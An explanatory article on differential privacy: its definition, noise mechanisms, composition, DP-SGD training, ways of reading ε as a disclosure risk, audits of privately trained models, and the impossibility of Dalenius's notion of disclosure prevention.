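# What differential privacy promises individuals, and what statistical models can still reveal about them

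## What differential privacy promises and how noise provides it

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the results of a data analysis are almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data went into it. The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise to a result before publishing it, enough to hide any single person's contribution but not so much that the overall pattern disappears. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) set out the definition. The US Census Bureau has since applied it to the results of the 2020 census, and *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists Apple, Google, Meta and LinkedIn among the companies that use it. The guarantee covers only the effect of a person's own data. Anyone who reads a published statistic or uses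 a trained model can still draw conclusions about that person from patterns among other people, and researchers disagree about whether such conclusions invade privacy.

### Why exact statistics give records away

A hospital or a statistics office usually wants to publish something useful about its records without exposing anyone in them. Deleting the names is not enough. In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts released health records of state employees without names, addresses or social security numbers, but with sex, zip code and date of birth. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 20 dollars to compare with the health records. Six people in the city shared the birth date of the governor, William Weld. Three were men, and only one of those lived in Weld's zip code. This let Sweeney identify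 Weld's health records, which she sent to his office.

Totals and averages can reveal one person's data even though no single record appears in them, because two of them can cover groups that differ by exactly one person. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000. It then hires a 26th employee, Rick, and updates the average to $505,000. Total pay has gone from $12.5 million to $13.13 million, so Rick earns $630,000. Both averages cover at least 25 people, so a rule against publishing statistics on very small groups would not have prevented the subtraction.

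Dinur and Nissim showed in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (2003) that an attacker can rebuild almost a whole database, even from answers that contain errors. Suppose the database holds one secret bit for each person, 1 for someone with a certain disease and 0 for someone without it. The attacker has the number of 1s in every possible group of people, with each answer wrong by up to E. Dwork, Smith and colleagues give a short proof in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* that the attacker can then work out everyone's bit with at most 4E mistakes.

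The attacker goes through every possible assignment of 0s and 1s to the people and stops at one that fits all the published answers to within E. The search always succeeds because the true assignment fits. The published answers include a total for every group, so they include one for the group of all people whose true bit is 0, even though the attacker does not know who is in it. That group's true total is 0, so its published total is at most E, and its total under the attacker's assignment is within E of the published one. The attacker's assignment therefore contains at most 2E false 1s. By the same reasoning, applied to the people whose true bit is 1, it contains at most 2E false 0s. In a database of 1,000 people with answers that are off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 people right.

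This version of the attack needs an astronomical number of answers and an equally long search. Later versions need far less. Cynthia Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin found one in 2008 that uses about two questions per person and runs in seconds on an ordinary computer. For 10,000 people, that is about 20,000 counts, and if each count is right to within seven people, the attacker recovers at least nine in ten of the secret bits. The attack works for every possible pattern of bits, so it extracts facts about these particular people without relying on any link between the disease and, say, age or smoking. The US Census Bureau later tried a reconstruction on its own published tables, and the results became part of the dispute over the 2020 census.

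Anyone who publishes statistics therefore has to limit how many answers they give, how accurate those answers are, or both. Differential privacy is a way to measure how much limiting is enough.

### The definition

Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and returns an output, which might be a number, a table or a trained model. The literature calls M a mechanism. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ only in the data of one protected unit, for now one person. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

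Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the ratio of the two probabilities always lies between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. The maximum factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 148 at ε = 5. At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless. The next section explains what a given ε means as a risk to a person.

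The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M. The data are treated as fixed, and the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbours. The guarantee therefore assumes nothing about how the data arose or what an observer already knows, and it holds even against a strong adversary, an imagined observer who knows every record except the target's. The inequality also rules out exact answers. Any non-random procedure whose output depends on the data gives different outputs for some pair of neighbours, so each of those outputs has probability 1 under one dataset and 0 under the other, which no finite ε allows.

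Differential privacy deliberately compares probabilities by their ratio, whereas cryptographers usually use the difference. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in the journal version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, consider a procedure that publishes a random sample of complete records. If each record has a one in a thousand chance of publication, one person's participation changes the probability of any result by at most 0.001. But in a database of a million people, the procedure exposes about a thousand of them completely. Dwork and colleagues reject this as a "lottery" philosophy. The procedure fails the ratio test because an output containing Alice's record is possible when she is in the data but has probability zero when she is not.

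Most applications nevertheless use a looser version with a second number, δ:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

People often describe δ as the probability that the guarantee fails, which Fioretto and colleagues say is close but not exactly right. The lottery satisfies the looser definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, which shows why δ has to be tiny. The usual rule is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

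### What counts as one person's data

Neighbouring datasets are commonly defined in one of two ways. Under the add/remove convention, one dataset is the other plus one record. Under the replace-one convention, both have the same size and one record has different contents. The 2006 paper used replacement and treated the size of the database as known, while the 2017 version uses adding and removing. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with privacy parameter ε under add/remove may have as much as 2ε under replace-one. Published values of ε are therefore comparable only if they follow the same convention.

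A second choice is the privacy unit, or what counts as one protected contribution. If a hospital keeps one row per visit and protects rows, then ε limits what an output reveals about a single visit, and a patient who came twenty times has much weaker protection than one who came once. In a social network, the unit might be a single friendship or a person along with all their friendships, and protecting the whole person takes far more noise.

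### Adding noise to a count

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the query, which is the most that one privacy unit can change the exact answer. A count of patients with diabetes has sensitivity 1, because adding or removing one patient changes it by at most 1. Fioretto and colleagues calculate a sensitivity of 0.01 for the average age of 10,000 people with ages between 0 and 100. A sum of salaries has no finite sensitivity until the analyst caps each salary. In each case, the sensitivity is a property of the query and doesn't change with the data.

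The Laplace mechanism computes the exact answer and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides, with density

h(y) = (1/2b) × e^(−|y|/b).

The number b is the scale, and the standard deviation is √2 × b. The mechanism sets b to the sensitivity divided by ε. A hospital publishing its diabetes count with ε = 0.1 therefore needs noise of scale 1/0.1 = 10, with a standard deviation of about 14.

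Suppose that the true count is 100 with Alice's record and 99 without it, and that the hospital publishes 107. The published value is 7 away from one count and 8 away from the other. The density of the noise is (1/20) × e^−0.7, about 0.0248, at a distance of 7, and (1/20) × e^−0.8, about 0.0225, at a distance of 8. Their ratio is e^0.1, about 1.105. If the hospital had published 90, the distances would have been 10 and 9 and the ratio e^−0.1, about 0.905. No published value can do worse than this. The two counts are one apart, so the distances from any third number to each of them differ by at most 1, and each unit of distance changes the density by a factor of e^0.1. For a general query f with sensitivity Δ and any output t, the same argument reads

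h(t − f(D)) / h(t − f(D′)) = e^((|t − f(D′)| − |t − f(D)|)/b) ≤ e^(Δ/b) = e^ε.

Seeing 107 is therefore very weak evidence that Alice is in the data, and seeing 90 is equally weak evidence that she is not.

Gaussian (bell-curve) noise does not have this property. Its density falls by a larger factor with each step away from the center, so the ratio between the two densities grows without limit as outputs get farther from the true count. Such outputs are very rare, and δ accounts for them.

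With noise of scale 10, the published count lies within 30 of the truth 95% of the time. The size of the database does not affect the noise, so this holds for a clinic and for a whole country. An error of 30 is less than a tenth of one percent of a count of 40,000 but more than twice a count of 12, so the noise mainly reduces the accuracy of statistics about small places and rare conditions.

### Repeated queries, groups and later processing

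If the hospital answers a second question about the same patients with fresh noise, the probabilities of the two outputs multiply, and so do the ratios, so the values of ε add up. Twenty counts at ε = 0.1 each give a total of ε = 2, which means the ratio can reach about 7.4, compared with 1.105 for a single count. This rule, called composition, holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, and it holds across institutions. Dwork and colleagues mention two hospitals with overlapping patients that each publish an ε-differentially private analysis without consulting the other. A patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε.

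Practitioners therefore treat ε as a budget. To keep the total at 0.1 over twenty counts, the hospital can use only 0.005 for each, which means noise of scale 200. The reconstruction attack fails for the same reason. With a total of ε = 1 for 20,000 counts, each count carries noise of scale 20,000. The database has only 10,000 people, so the answers are useless to everyone, including the attacker.

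Some sets of queries cause less privacy loss than their number suggests. In a histogram, such as a table of patients by age group, each person falls into only one cell. Adding a person changes one cell by 1, so the whole table has sensitivity 1, and noise of scale 1/ε in every cell is enough, however many cells there are. Simple addition also overstates the total loss from a long series of queries if one accepts a small δ, because the losses from different queries partly cancel. Under a theorem that Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan published in 2010, 10,000 queries at ε = 0.01 give a total ε of about 5.8 with δ at one in 100,000, while simple addition gives 100.

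Older methods lack such a rule. One of them, k-anonymity, blurs attributes such as age and zip code until each record matches at least k − 1 others on those attributes. Fioretto and colleagues describe a woman, Marcia, in two datasets anonymized this way with k = 4, one of state employees and one of a credit advice firm's customers. In each dataset, four records match her age group and region. Only one credit score, 613, occurs in both groups of four, so it must be hers.

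The protection of a group follows from the definition in much the same way. Removing a family of five from a dataset one member at a time takes five steps, each of which changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. The family therefore has a guarantee of 5ε, and a group of k people has kε. At ε = 0.1, the probability of an output can change by a factor of up to about 1.65 for a family of five. For a group of 100 the limit is about 22,000, which is no protection in practice. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, expects privacy bounds "to disintegrate with increasing group size", because the purpose of a statistic is to disclose information about large groups.

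Nothing done to an output afterwards can weaken the guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the original data. This property is called post-processing. A statistics office can round a noisy count, or replace a count of −3 with 0, without any loss of privacy. The guarantee holds however clever the observer is, because any conclusion someone might draw corresponds to the set of outputs that would lead to it, and the inequality already covers every set of outputs. The property also covers combining the output with outside information, including information that does not exist yet, so the method that identified Weld's records cannot raise the ε of a noisy count.

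### Origins

The oldest ancestor of the method is a survey technique for asking embarrassing questions. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed that each person spin a pointer out of the interviewer's sight. It lands on "A" with probability p and on "B" otherwise, and the person reports only whether it points to their own group. With p = 0.75, a member of group A says yes three times in four and a member of group B one time in four. The interviewer cannot be sure which group anyone belongs to but can still estimate the size of group A, though this takes a larger sample. If half the population belongs to A, Warner calculated, estimating that share with a standard deviation of 0.05 takes about 400 people, compared with 100 if everyone answered a direct question truthfully. In modern terms the procedure is differentially private with e^ε = 3, or ε of about 1.1, although Warner's aim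 was more honest answers and the paper contains no general definition of privacy.

Warner's scheme adds noise to each answer, so the interviewer never has the true data. The Laplace mechanism relies on a trusted party that holds the exact records and adds noise once, to the result. Dwork and colleagues compare the two for a count over n people and find the trusted party's error is smaller by a factor of roughly √n.

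After the 2003 reconstruction result, Dinur, Nissim, Dwork and others worked out how many noisy sums a database could safely release. Their definitions in those years allowed a large loss of privacy with negligible probability, much as δ does now. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith presented their paper at a cryptography conference in New York in March 2006. It contained the ε definition, the concept of sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism, but used the term "ε-indistinguishability". The name "differential privacy", which Michael Schroeder suggested, first appeared in Dwork's paper of July 2006. That paper motivates the definition by proving that an older and more ambitious aim, set out by the statistician Tore Dalenius in 1977, is impossible. The two papers have caused some confusion about credit. *Still A Brilliant Idea* (2015), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, named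 all four as the inventors and apologised for an earlier post that had given Dwork the main credit.

### From counts to trained models

A machine learning model is also an output of a computation on data, so the definition applies to it unchanged. But nobody can say directly how much one training example changes the millions or billions of parameters in a neural network. The standard solution is DP-SGD, a modification of the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, each step takes a small random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error on that example. The step then adjusts the parameters using the average of these gradients. DP-SGD first shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C, so that no example can shift the sum of the gradients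 by more than C. It then adds Gaussian noise, in proportion to C, to the sum before updating the parameters. C serves as the sensitivity, and the noise is added as it was to the count, but to a long list of numbers instead of one. *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography* (Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang, 2022), a reading list for a Harvard course, lists papers in this line of work by Song and colleagues (2013), Bassily and colleagues (2014) and Abadi and colleagues (2016).

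Training takes thousands of steps, and composition adds up their privacy losses. Choosing batches at random reduces the loss at each step. If each batch holds 500 examples out of 50,000, a given example is used in about one step in a hundred, and since no observer knows which steps those were, each step loses much less privacy than its noise alone would suggest. Abadi and colleagues introduced a tighter way to add up the losses, which made the totals small enough for deep networks. The result is one ε and one δ for the whole run. By post-processing, they cover the finished model and any number of its outputs, as far as the training data are concerned. Limiting gradients and adding noise reduce the model's accuracy, especially on unusual examples, which tend to have long gradients and few similar examples in the data. The basic method protects one training example at a time, so someone who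 contributed forty photographs has only the much weaker guarantee that applies to a group of forty.

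## How much a result can reveal about whether someone took part

The value of ε limits how much an output can change anyone's belief about whether a particular person is in the data. In the hospital example, the published count of 107 is 1.105 times as likely with Alice's record as without it. An observer who knows all the other records and initially thought there was a 50% chance that Alice was in the data should raise that estimate to 52.5%.

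### From ε to an updated belief

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Its simplest form is in odds: the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the observer starts with probability p that Alice is in the data, the old odds are p/(1−p). Under ε-differential privacy the multiplier lies between e^−ε and e^ε for every possible output. Turning the highest and lowest possible odds back into probabilities gives

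p / (p + (1−p)e^ε) ≤ updated probability ≤ p / (p + (1−p)e^−ε).

The table gives these limits for an observer who starts undecided and for one who starts by thinking Alice is very unlikely to be in the data.

| ε | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% to 52.5% | 0.91% to 1.10% |
| 1 | 27% to 73% | 0.37% to 2.7% |
| 2 | 12% to 88% | 0.14% to 6.9% |
| 10 | 0.005% to 99.995% | 0.00005% to 99.6% |

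At ε = 10 the limits rule out very little, since even an observer who starts at 1% could end up almost certain. In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) prove that, conversely, any procedure that keeps beliefs inside these limits for every dataset, person and starting probability is ε-differentially private.

Differential privacy lets a result raise an observer's probability by at most a factor of e^ε, and Kazan and colleagues argue that ε limits the absolute change too. They are replying to critics who say that differential privacy controls the wrong kind of risk because people care more about absolute changes. A rise from one in a million to two in a million hardly matters, while a much smaller relative rise may matter a great deal to someone whose secret is already half known. Whatever the starting point, the probability can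 move by at most (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is 2.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 24.5 points at ε = 1. The largest change at ε = 1 is from 38% to 62%.

When δ is above zero, an output can occasionally push a belief outside the limits, and the chance of this is not simply δ. Kazan and colleagues show that one can pick any tolerable failure probability δ′ larger than δ, and the limits then hold with probability at least 1 − δ′ if ε is replaced by

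ε′ = log((δ′e^ε + δ)/(δ′ − δ)).

If δ′ is much larger than δ, ε′ is almost the same as ε. For example, a company might ask employees whether they feel supported by their manager and give the manager a noisy count of the answers, with ε = 0.1 and δ equal to one in ten million. In the worst case, the manager knows that everyone else will answer yes and thinks there is a 50% chance that the last employee will answer no. With at least 99% probability, the manager's estimate after seeing the count is within about 2.5 percentage points of 50%.

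Repeated releases weaken this protection quickly. Kazan and colleagues consider a subscription service that publishes statistics about its users every day, with a daily privacy loss equal to that of one count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 7. For an observer who starts at 50%, the upper limit on the belief that a given person subscribes reaches 83% after a week, 96% after a month and over 99% after 58 days. The limit rises more slowly when the total loss is calculated with a tighter composition rule. For a series of queries at ε = 0.05 each, it passes 80% after 28 queries if the losses are simply added, and after 96 under the tightest known rule, which allows a 5% chance of failure.

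### False alarms and misses

An observer may want a decision instead of a probability. Any rule for deciding whether Alice is in the data can go wrong in two ways: it can raise a false alarm when she is absent, or miss her when she is present. A rule that ignores the output and accuses her at random 5% of the time has a false-alarm rate of 5% and catches her 5% of the time. Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou showed in 2010 that no rule based on an ε-differentially private output can do much better when ε is small:

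- the chance of catching her is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate;
- the chance of correctly clearing her when she is absent is at most e^ε times the chance of missing her.

Both follow from the definition, because the outputs that lead the rule to accuse Alice form one of the sets S that the definition covers. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best possible rule catches Alice 5.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, 13.6% at ε = 1, 37% at ε = 2 and 98% at ε = 4. If Alice is equally likely to be in or out, no rule is right more than a fraction e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* that this is 73% at ε = 1, the same as the upper limit in the table for an observer who starts at 50%.

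Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) warn in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* that this reading sounds more reassuring than it is. People often paraphrase it as "the test accuses Alice about equally often whether or not she is there". That is also true of a lottery like the one Dwork and colleagues reject, which publishes a randomly chosen person's complete record. With the lottery, a rule that accuses Alice only when her record appears never raises a false alarm but sometimes catches her. Under ε-differential privacy, a rule that never raises a false alarm never catches anyone, because the chance of catching someone is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate.

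It therefore helps to look at every false-alarm rate at once. Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su built a version of the definition on this idea and called it f-differential privacy. Here f is a curve, and f(α) is the lowest miss rate that any rule with false-alarm rate α can achieve. With perfect privacy f(α) = 1 − α, the curve for random guessing. A procedure is f-differentially private if no rule, for any pair of neighbouring datasets, gets below the curve. The older definition corresponds to a curve made of straight lines,

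f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^−ε(1 − δ − α)},

and the Gaussian mechanism has the smooth curve

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

A mechanism with Gaussian noise satisfies a whole range of (ε, δ) pairs. The curve from any single pair lies below the true one almost everywhere, so relying on one pair overstates what an attacker could do. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Census Bureau, calculated the curve for the noise in the 2020 redistricting data. The attacker tries to tell a dataset containing someone's true record from one containing an altered record. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the best rule succeeds 74% of the time, and with a 1% rate, 49% of the time.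 A bound based only on the release's overall privacy parameter would have allowed 95% and 70%. The lower figures are still substantial, but they assume an attacker who knows everything else in the census and uses all the millions of noisy counts to study one person.

### What the observer would have believed anyway

The limits on belief in the table do not hold for every observer. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a clinical study of smoking and lung disease. An insurance company that knew of no connection between the two reads the results and raises its premiums for smokers. Its estimate of the risk to Alice, who smokes, may rise several-fold, even if the study used a tiny ε and Alice was never in it. No privacy definition that permits useful results can prevent this, so a valid statement about beliefs has to distinguish between what the observer learned from Alice's record and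 what it learned about people in general. Kazan and colleagues find three ways of doing this in the literature.

The most common approach is to assume a strong adversary who already has the records of everyone except the target. This adversary can learn nothing new about smokers in general from the other participants, so any change in belief about Alice must come from her own record. The table above and most published risk figures rest on this assumption. A limit that holds for this adversary also limits what a less informed one can learn from Alice's record, so the assumption is useful even if it seems extreme.

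Another approach is to assume that people's records are independent, meaning that no one's record carries information about anyone else's. Kazan and colleagues note that this would be a poor assumption for data on a contagious disease. Some critics argue that differential privacy's guarantee itself depends on this assumption, but its defenders deny this.

The remaining way is to compare the real world with one in which the procedure never used Alice's record. Kasiviswanathan and Smith worked out the details of this idea, which they credit to Dwork and Frank McSherry. Their observer starts by assigning a probability to every possible dataset. These starting beliefs can be anything, including that Alice's record is strongly linked to her brother's. In the real world, the observer sees the output and updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the imaginary world, the procedure runs on the same data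 with a fixed default value in place of Alice's record. The observer knows about the substitution, sees the same output and updates the same starting beliefs. A procedure is private in their sense if the two sets of updated beliefs are close for every output, every person and every set of starting beliefs.

The insurance company passes this test. It would raise Alice's premium whether or not she took part in the study, so its beliefs would be nearly the same either way, however much the study changed them.

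Under ε-differential privacy, the probability the observer assigns to any dataset differs between the two worlds by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The exponent is 2ε because Bayes' rule divides the probability of the output under one dataset by its average probability over all datasets, and the substitution can change each of these by a factor of up to e^ε. Kifer and colleagues reduce the bound to e^ε by replacing the target's record with a random draw from the observer's prediction about the target after seeing everyone else's records. The imaginary world then contains exactly the statistical knowledge that the other records provide. Both results hold regardless of what the observer knows or whether records are related.

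With Gaussian noise and a δ above zero, an observer's beliefs can depend heavily on one person's record. Kifer and colleagues adapt an example in which a dataset holds 100 people, all of them Hispanic. An attacker wrongly believes that 99 of them are not, and gives the last one, Jessie, a 1% chance of being Hispanic, so the attacker thinks the true count can only be 0 or 1. A count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 comes out at 101.3. That result is extremely unlikely under either count, but so much more likely under 1 than under 0 that the attacker becomes practically certain that Jessie is Hispanic. If a stand-in had replaced Jessie's record, the attacker would have stayed at 1%. Laplace noise cannot produce this effect, because its likelihood ratio stays within e^ε at any distance. For the (ε, δ) version, Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore promise only that the observer's beliefs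 with the real record and with a stand-in are close with high probability, if the data really do come from the distribution that the observer believes in. They also need δ to be smaller than about ε²/n, where n is the number of people, which is stricter than the usual rule of keeping it below 1/n.

### What ε = 10.6 means for the census

Large values of ε are common in practice, and the formulas above make them look useless. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, argue that this is largely because the formulas overstate the risk. They consider a strong adversary who tries to guess an unknown characteristic of the target (attribute inference), single out the target's record, or reconstruct the whole record. The baseline is the adversary's chance of success before seeing the output.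 They prove that for all three attacks, the chance of success after seeing the output is at most 1 − f(baseline), where f is the trade-off curve. They measure the risk by the gain, which is the difference between the two chances.

Their main case is the state-level data from the 2020 census, which has ε = 10.6 and a δ of one in ten billion. Under the standard formula, which uses only ε and δ, the chance of inferring an attribute could rise by more than 99 percentage points in the worst case. An analysis based on Rényi differential privacy, a variant that tracks the average size of the privacy loss as well as its extremes, lowers this to 73 points, and using the full trade-off curve lowers it to 52. The published tables and their noise are the same in all three calculations, so the figure falls only because the analysis is more precise.

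The gain also depends heavily on the baseline. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a condition that affects 1 in 10,000 people, and put the gain at less than 0.001 points. (The example is hypothetical, since the census does not ask about health.) The figure is reassuring partly because they measure success as average accuracy over the whole population. An attacker who answers "no" for everyone is right 99.99% of the time, which leaves at most 0.01 points to gain, and this average shows little about the few people who have the condition. They warn that an organisation could make a release look safe by choosing too low a baseline.

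These figures do not measure what an attacker can learn about someone from other people's records. The strong adversary already has all of those records, so anything they suggest about the target is part of the baseline and does not add to the gain. Suppose nearly everyone in a neighbourhood has the same ethnicity. The adversary can then guess the last resident's ethnicity before any table is published and very likely be right, even if the gain is zero. An ordinary reader without those records might learn the ethnicity of the whole neighbourhood from the published tables, but the 52 points do not measure that either.

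Tighter bounds are useful because they allow less noise for the same limit on risk. Kulynych and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short texts, with a limit of 15 points on the worst-case gain from reconstruction. Their analysis let them add about 20% less noise than the Rényi version, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

Swanberg and colleagues extend this kind of bound to attacks on many people at once. When δ = 0, an attacker does no better than if each guess were an independent coin toss that succeeds with the highest probability Bayes' rule allows for that person. If an attacker has a 1% chance of guessing each of 1,000 people's passwords without the output, the expected number of correct guesses is 10. At ε = 1, the output can raise it to at most about 27. The result requires the targets' data to be independent. If a family shares a password,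 for example, an attacker could guess it for all of them at once.

### Measuring what trained models leak

The ε of a model trained with DP-SGD is a proven upper limit, and the true privacy loss may be lower. The standard proof assumes that the attacker sees the model after every training step, but a company might release only the finished model, or only let people send it queries. Developers have a strong reason to hope that the limit is loose, because models trained with a small ε have been much less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results up to 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. The best accuracy at an ε of about 1 was 60%, compared with over 99% without privacy. Getting above 80% took an ε of about 8, which allows one person's participation to change the probability of a result by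 a factor of about 3,000.

Auditors check this by attacking the model themselves. They add a canary, an unusual example such as a photograph with the wrong label, to the training data. They train many models with the canary and many without, and look for a rule that tells the two groups apart, typically based on how confidently a model gives the canary its wrong label. If the rule flags 40% of the models trained with the canary and 5% of those trained without it, the ratio is 8, so the true ε must be at least log 8, or about 2.1, apart from small corrections for δ and chance. A better rule might have found a larger ratio, so an audit gives only a lower bound on how much a model leaks.

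For DP-SGD, the best audits come close to the proven limit. According to Modi and colleagues, auditors have measured values within about 30% of it in a range of settings, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. Training hundreds of models takes a lot of computation, so in newer methods auditors train just one, include or leave out each of many canaries at random, and count how many of these choices they can guess. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes a single-run audit that recovers 63% to 84% of the theoretical ε at 95% confidence. With 100 canaries, it gives tighter results than earlier single-run methods did with almost 2,500. It also exposes programming errors that the earlier methods missed. One of the errors tested was noise scaled for a gradient limit half as large as the one used in training.

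The gap is much wider for language models audited after the fact. In one setting, *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a measured value of 0.086, with a margin of 0.021, for Pythia-1b, a small open model trained with ε = 5. The audit may have been too weak to find the leakage, so this result does not show that the model is almost perfectly private. Similarly, Swanberg and colleagues note that the best attacks for reconstructing whole training examples have failed against models trained with ε from a hundred to a billion. The guarantee is practically meaningless at those values, so the failures show how hard reconstruction is for present methods, and a better attack could succeed.

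Sometimes the measured leakage is higher than the claimed limit. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, audited single training steps in four published systems, three of which use Opacus, Meta's open-source library for private training. All four leaked more than their stated guarantee allowed. DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of the gradients, and the paper traces the problem to the next step, where many implementations divide by the actual or expected size of the batch. The usual proof covers only the sum and treats the division as harmless post-processing. That would be correct if the divisor were a fixed public number, but the size of the batch depends on whether Alice is in it. Adding her example makes the divisor slightly larger and the noise in the result slightly smaller. Nobody could detect this difference in a single number, but a neural network has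 a huge number of parameters, each with its own noise, and an attacker can combine them to estimate the scale of the noise quite accurately. The leakage therefore grows with the size of the model. In some cases, Wang and colleagues calculate that an attacker who misses half the time can keep false alarms below 20%, where the accepted analysis had put the minimum above 40%. Their measurements come from small datasets because thorough audits of large ones take too much computation.

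Modi and colleagues also show how easily a low measured ε can mislead. They modified DP-SGD to filter out suspicious-looking examples during training. The filter uses only information from the privately trained model itself, so the proven ε stays the same. Under a wide range of published audits, the measured ε fell to about zero, and the model lost almost no accuracy. The researchers leave open whether the filtered method leaks less than the theory allows or whether existing audits, developed almost entirely against ordinary DP-SGD, cannot detect its leakage.

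## The view that privacy is lost only through taking part

The limits on belief and the audits described above measure the effect of a person's own record. The founders of differential privacy chose this measure after showing that a more ambitious one could not be achieved. They hold that a data holder should protect people from the consequences of taking part, and that what readers learn about someone from other people's data is a separate matter.

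### Dalenius's definition of disclosure

In 1977 Tore Dalenius wrote that a disclosure takes place if published statistics let someone determine a characteristic of a person more accurately than is possible without them. This can happen even if the survey behind the statistics did not ask about that characteristic or include that person. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), a US government document to which Dalenius contributed, reprints his definition almost word for word.

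By this standard, nearly every useful statistic discloses something about many people. The committee accepted this, pointing out that any table reveals something, at least approximately, about everyone known to be in it. It warned that demanding zero risk "would end a large proportion of all releases now being made", and used the definition to help agencies judge how much disclosure to accept.

Computer scientists later treated the definition as a goal. A reader should learn nothing about a person from a database that the reader could not have learned without it. *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, 2011) explains that this goal is appealing because it covers every kind of harm without listing any, and because it counts only what the database adds to a reader's knowledge. A statistics office is therefore not to blame for what people reveal about themselves on the web. The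 goal also resembles semantic security, the standard that Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali set for encryption five years after the definition appeared, which requires that an eavesdropper learn nothing about a message from its encrypted form that they could not have learned without it.

Learning about people in general changes our beliefs about each of them. Dwork imagines a reader who wrongly thinks that everyone has two left feet. The database shows that almost everyone has one left and one right foot, which drastically changes the reader's beliefs about every person, but hardly anyone would call this a breach of privacy.

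### The impossibility theorem

A reader can also learn something that does look like a breach. In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is a sensitive secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but can infer little about her height from this alone. If the database puts the Lithuanian average at 5 feet 6 inches, they now know that Gross is 5 feet 4. This works even if Gross is not in the database, and because she is not Lithuanian, including her would not change that average.

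Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, generalize this example to a theorem covering any useful way of releasing data and almost any definition of a breach. They call a release useful if it gives an analyst most of the answers to some list of questions and the analyst could not have predicted those answers. An empty page or a page of random numbers is trivially safe but does not count as useful. They write the answers as a string of bits and measure its unpredictability by its min-entropy, which is k bits if the most likely string has a probability of 1 in 2^k.

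Their definition of a breach is equally general. It consists of a rule that takes the database and a piece of text, and decides whether producing that text would be a breach. The text might be "Alice has HIV", for instance. Three conditions keep the rule from being trivial:

- Someone who knows only general facts about the population almost never manages to produce a breach, since otherwise there would be no privacy to lose.
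- Someone who holds the entire database can almost always produce one, since otherwise the agency could safely publish everything.
- Someone who reads the release but has no outside information almost never manages it either, so the release does provide some privacy.

Dwork and Naor then show how to construct a hint that is worthless alone but gives away a secret to anyone who has read the release. The author of the hint sees the whole database and proceeds as follows:

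1. Find a breach and write it as a string of ℓ bits, y.
2. Work out the answers that the analyst will get from the release, and distil from them ℓ almost perfectly random bits, r. The tool for this is a randomness extractor, which turns a long and partly predictable string into a shorter one that is close to uniformly random, with the help of a short random seed.
3. Compare y and r bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The hint is the result, together with the seed.

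If the secret is 1011 and the random bits r are 0110, the hint is 1101. An analyst who has read the release can compute 0110 from the answers and the seed, repeat the comparison, and recover 1011. To anyone else, 1101 could stand for any four-bit secret, because for each one an equally likely r would give the same hint. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. In the height example, the Lithuanian average corresponds to r and "two inches shorter" is the hint.

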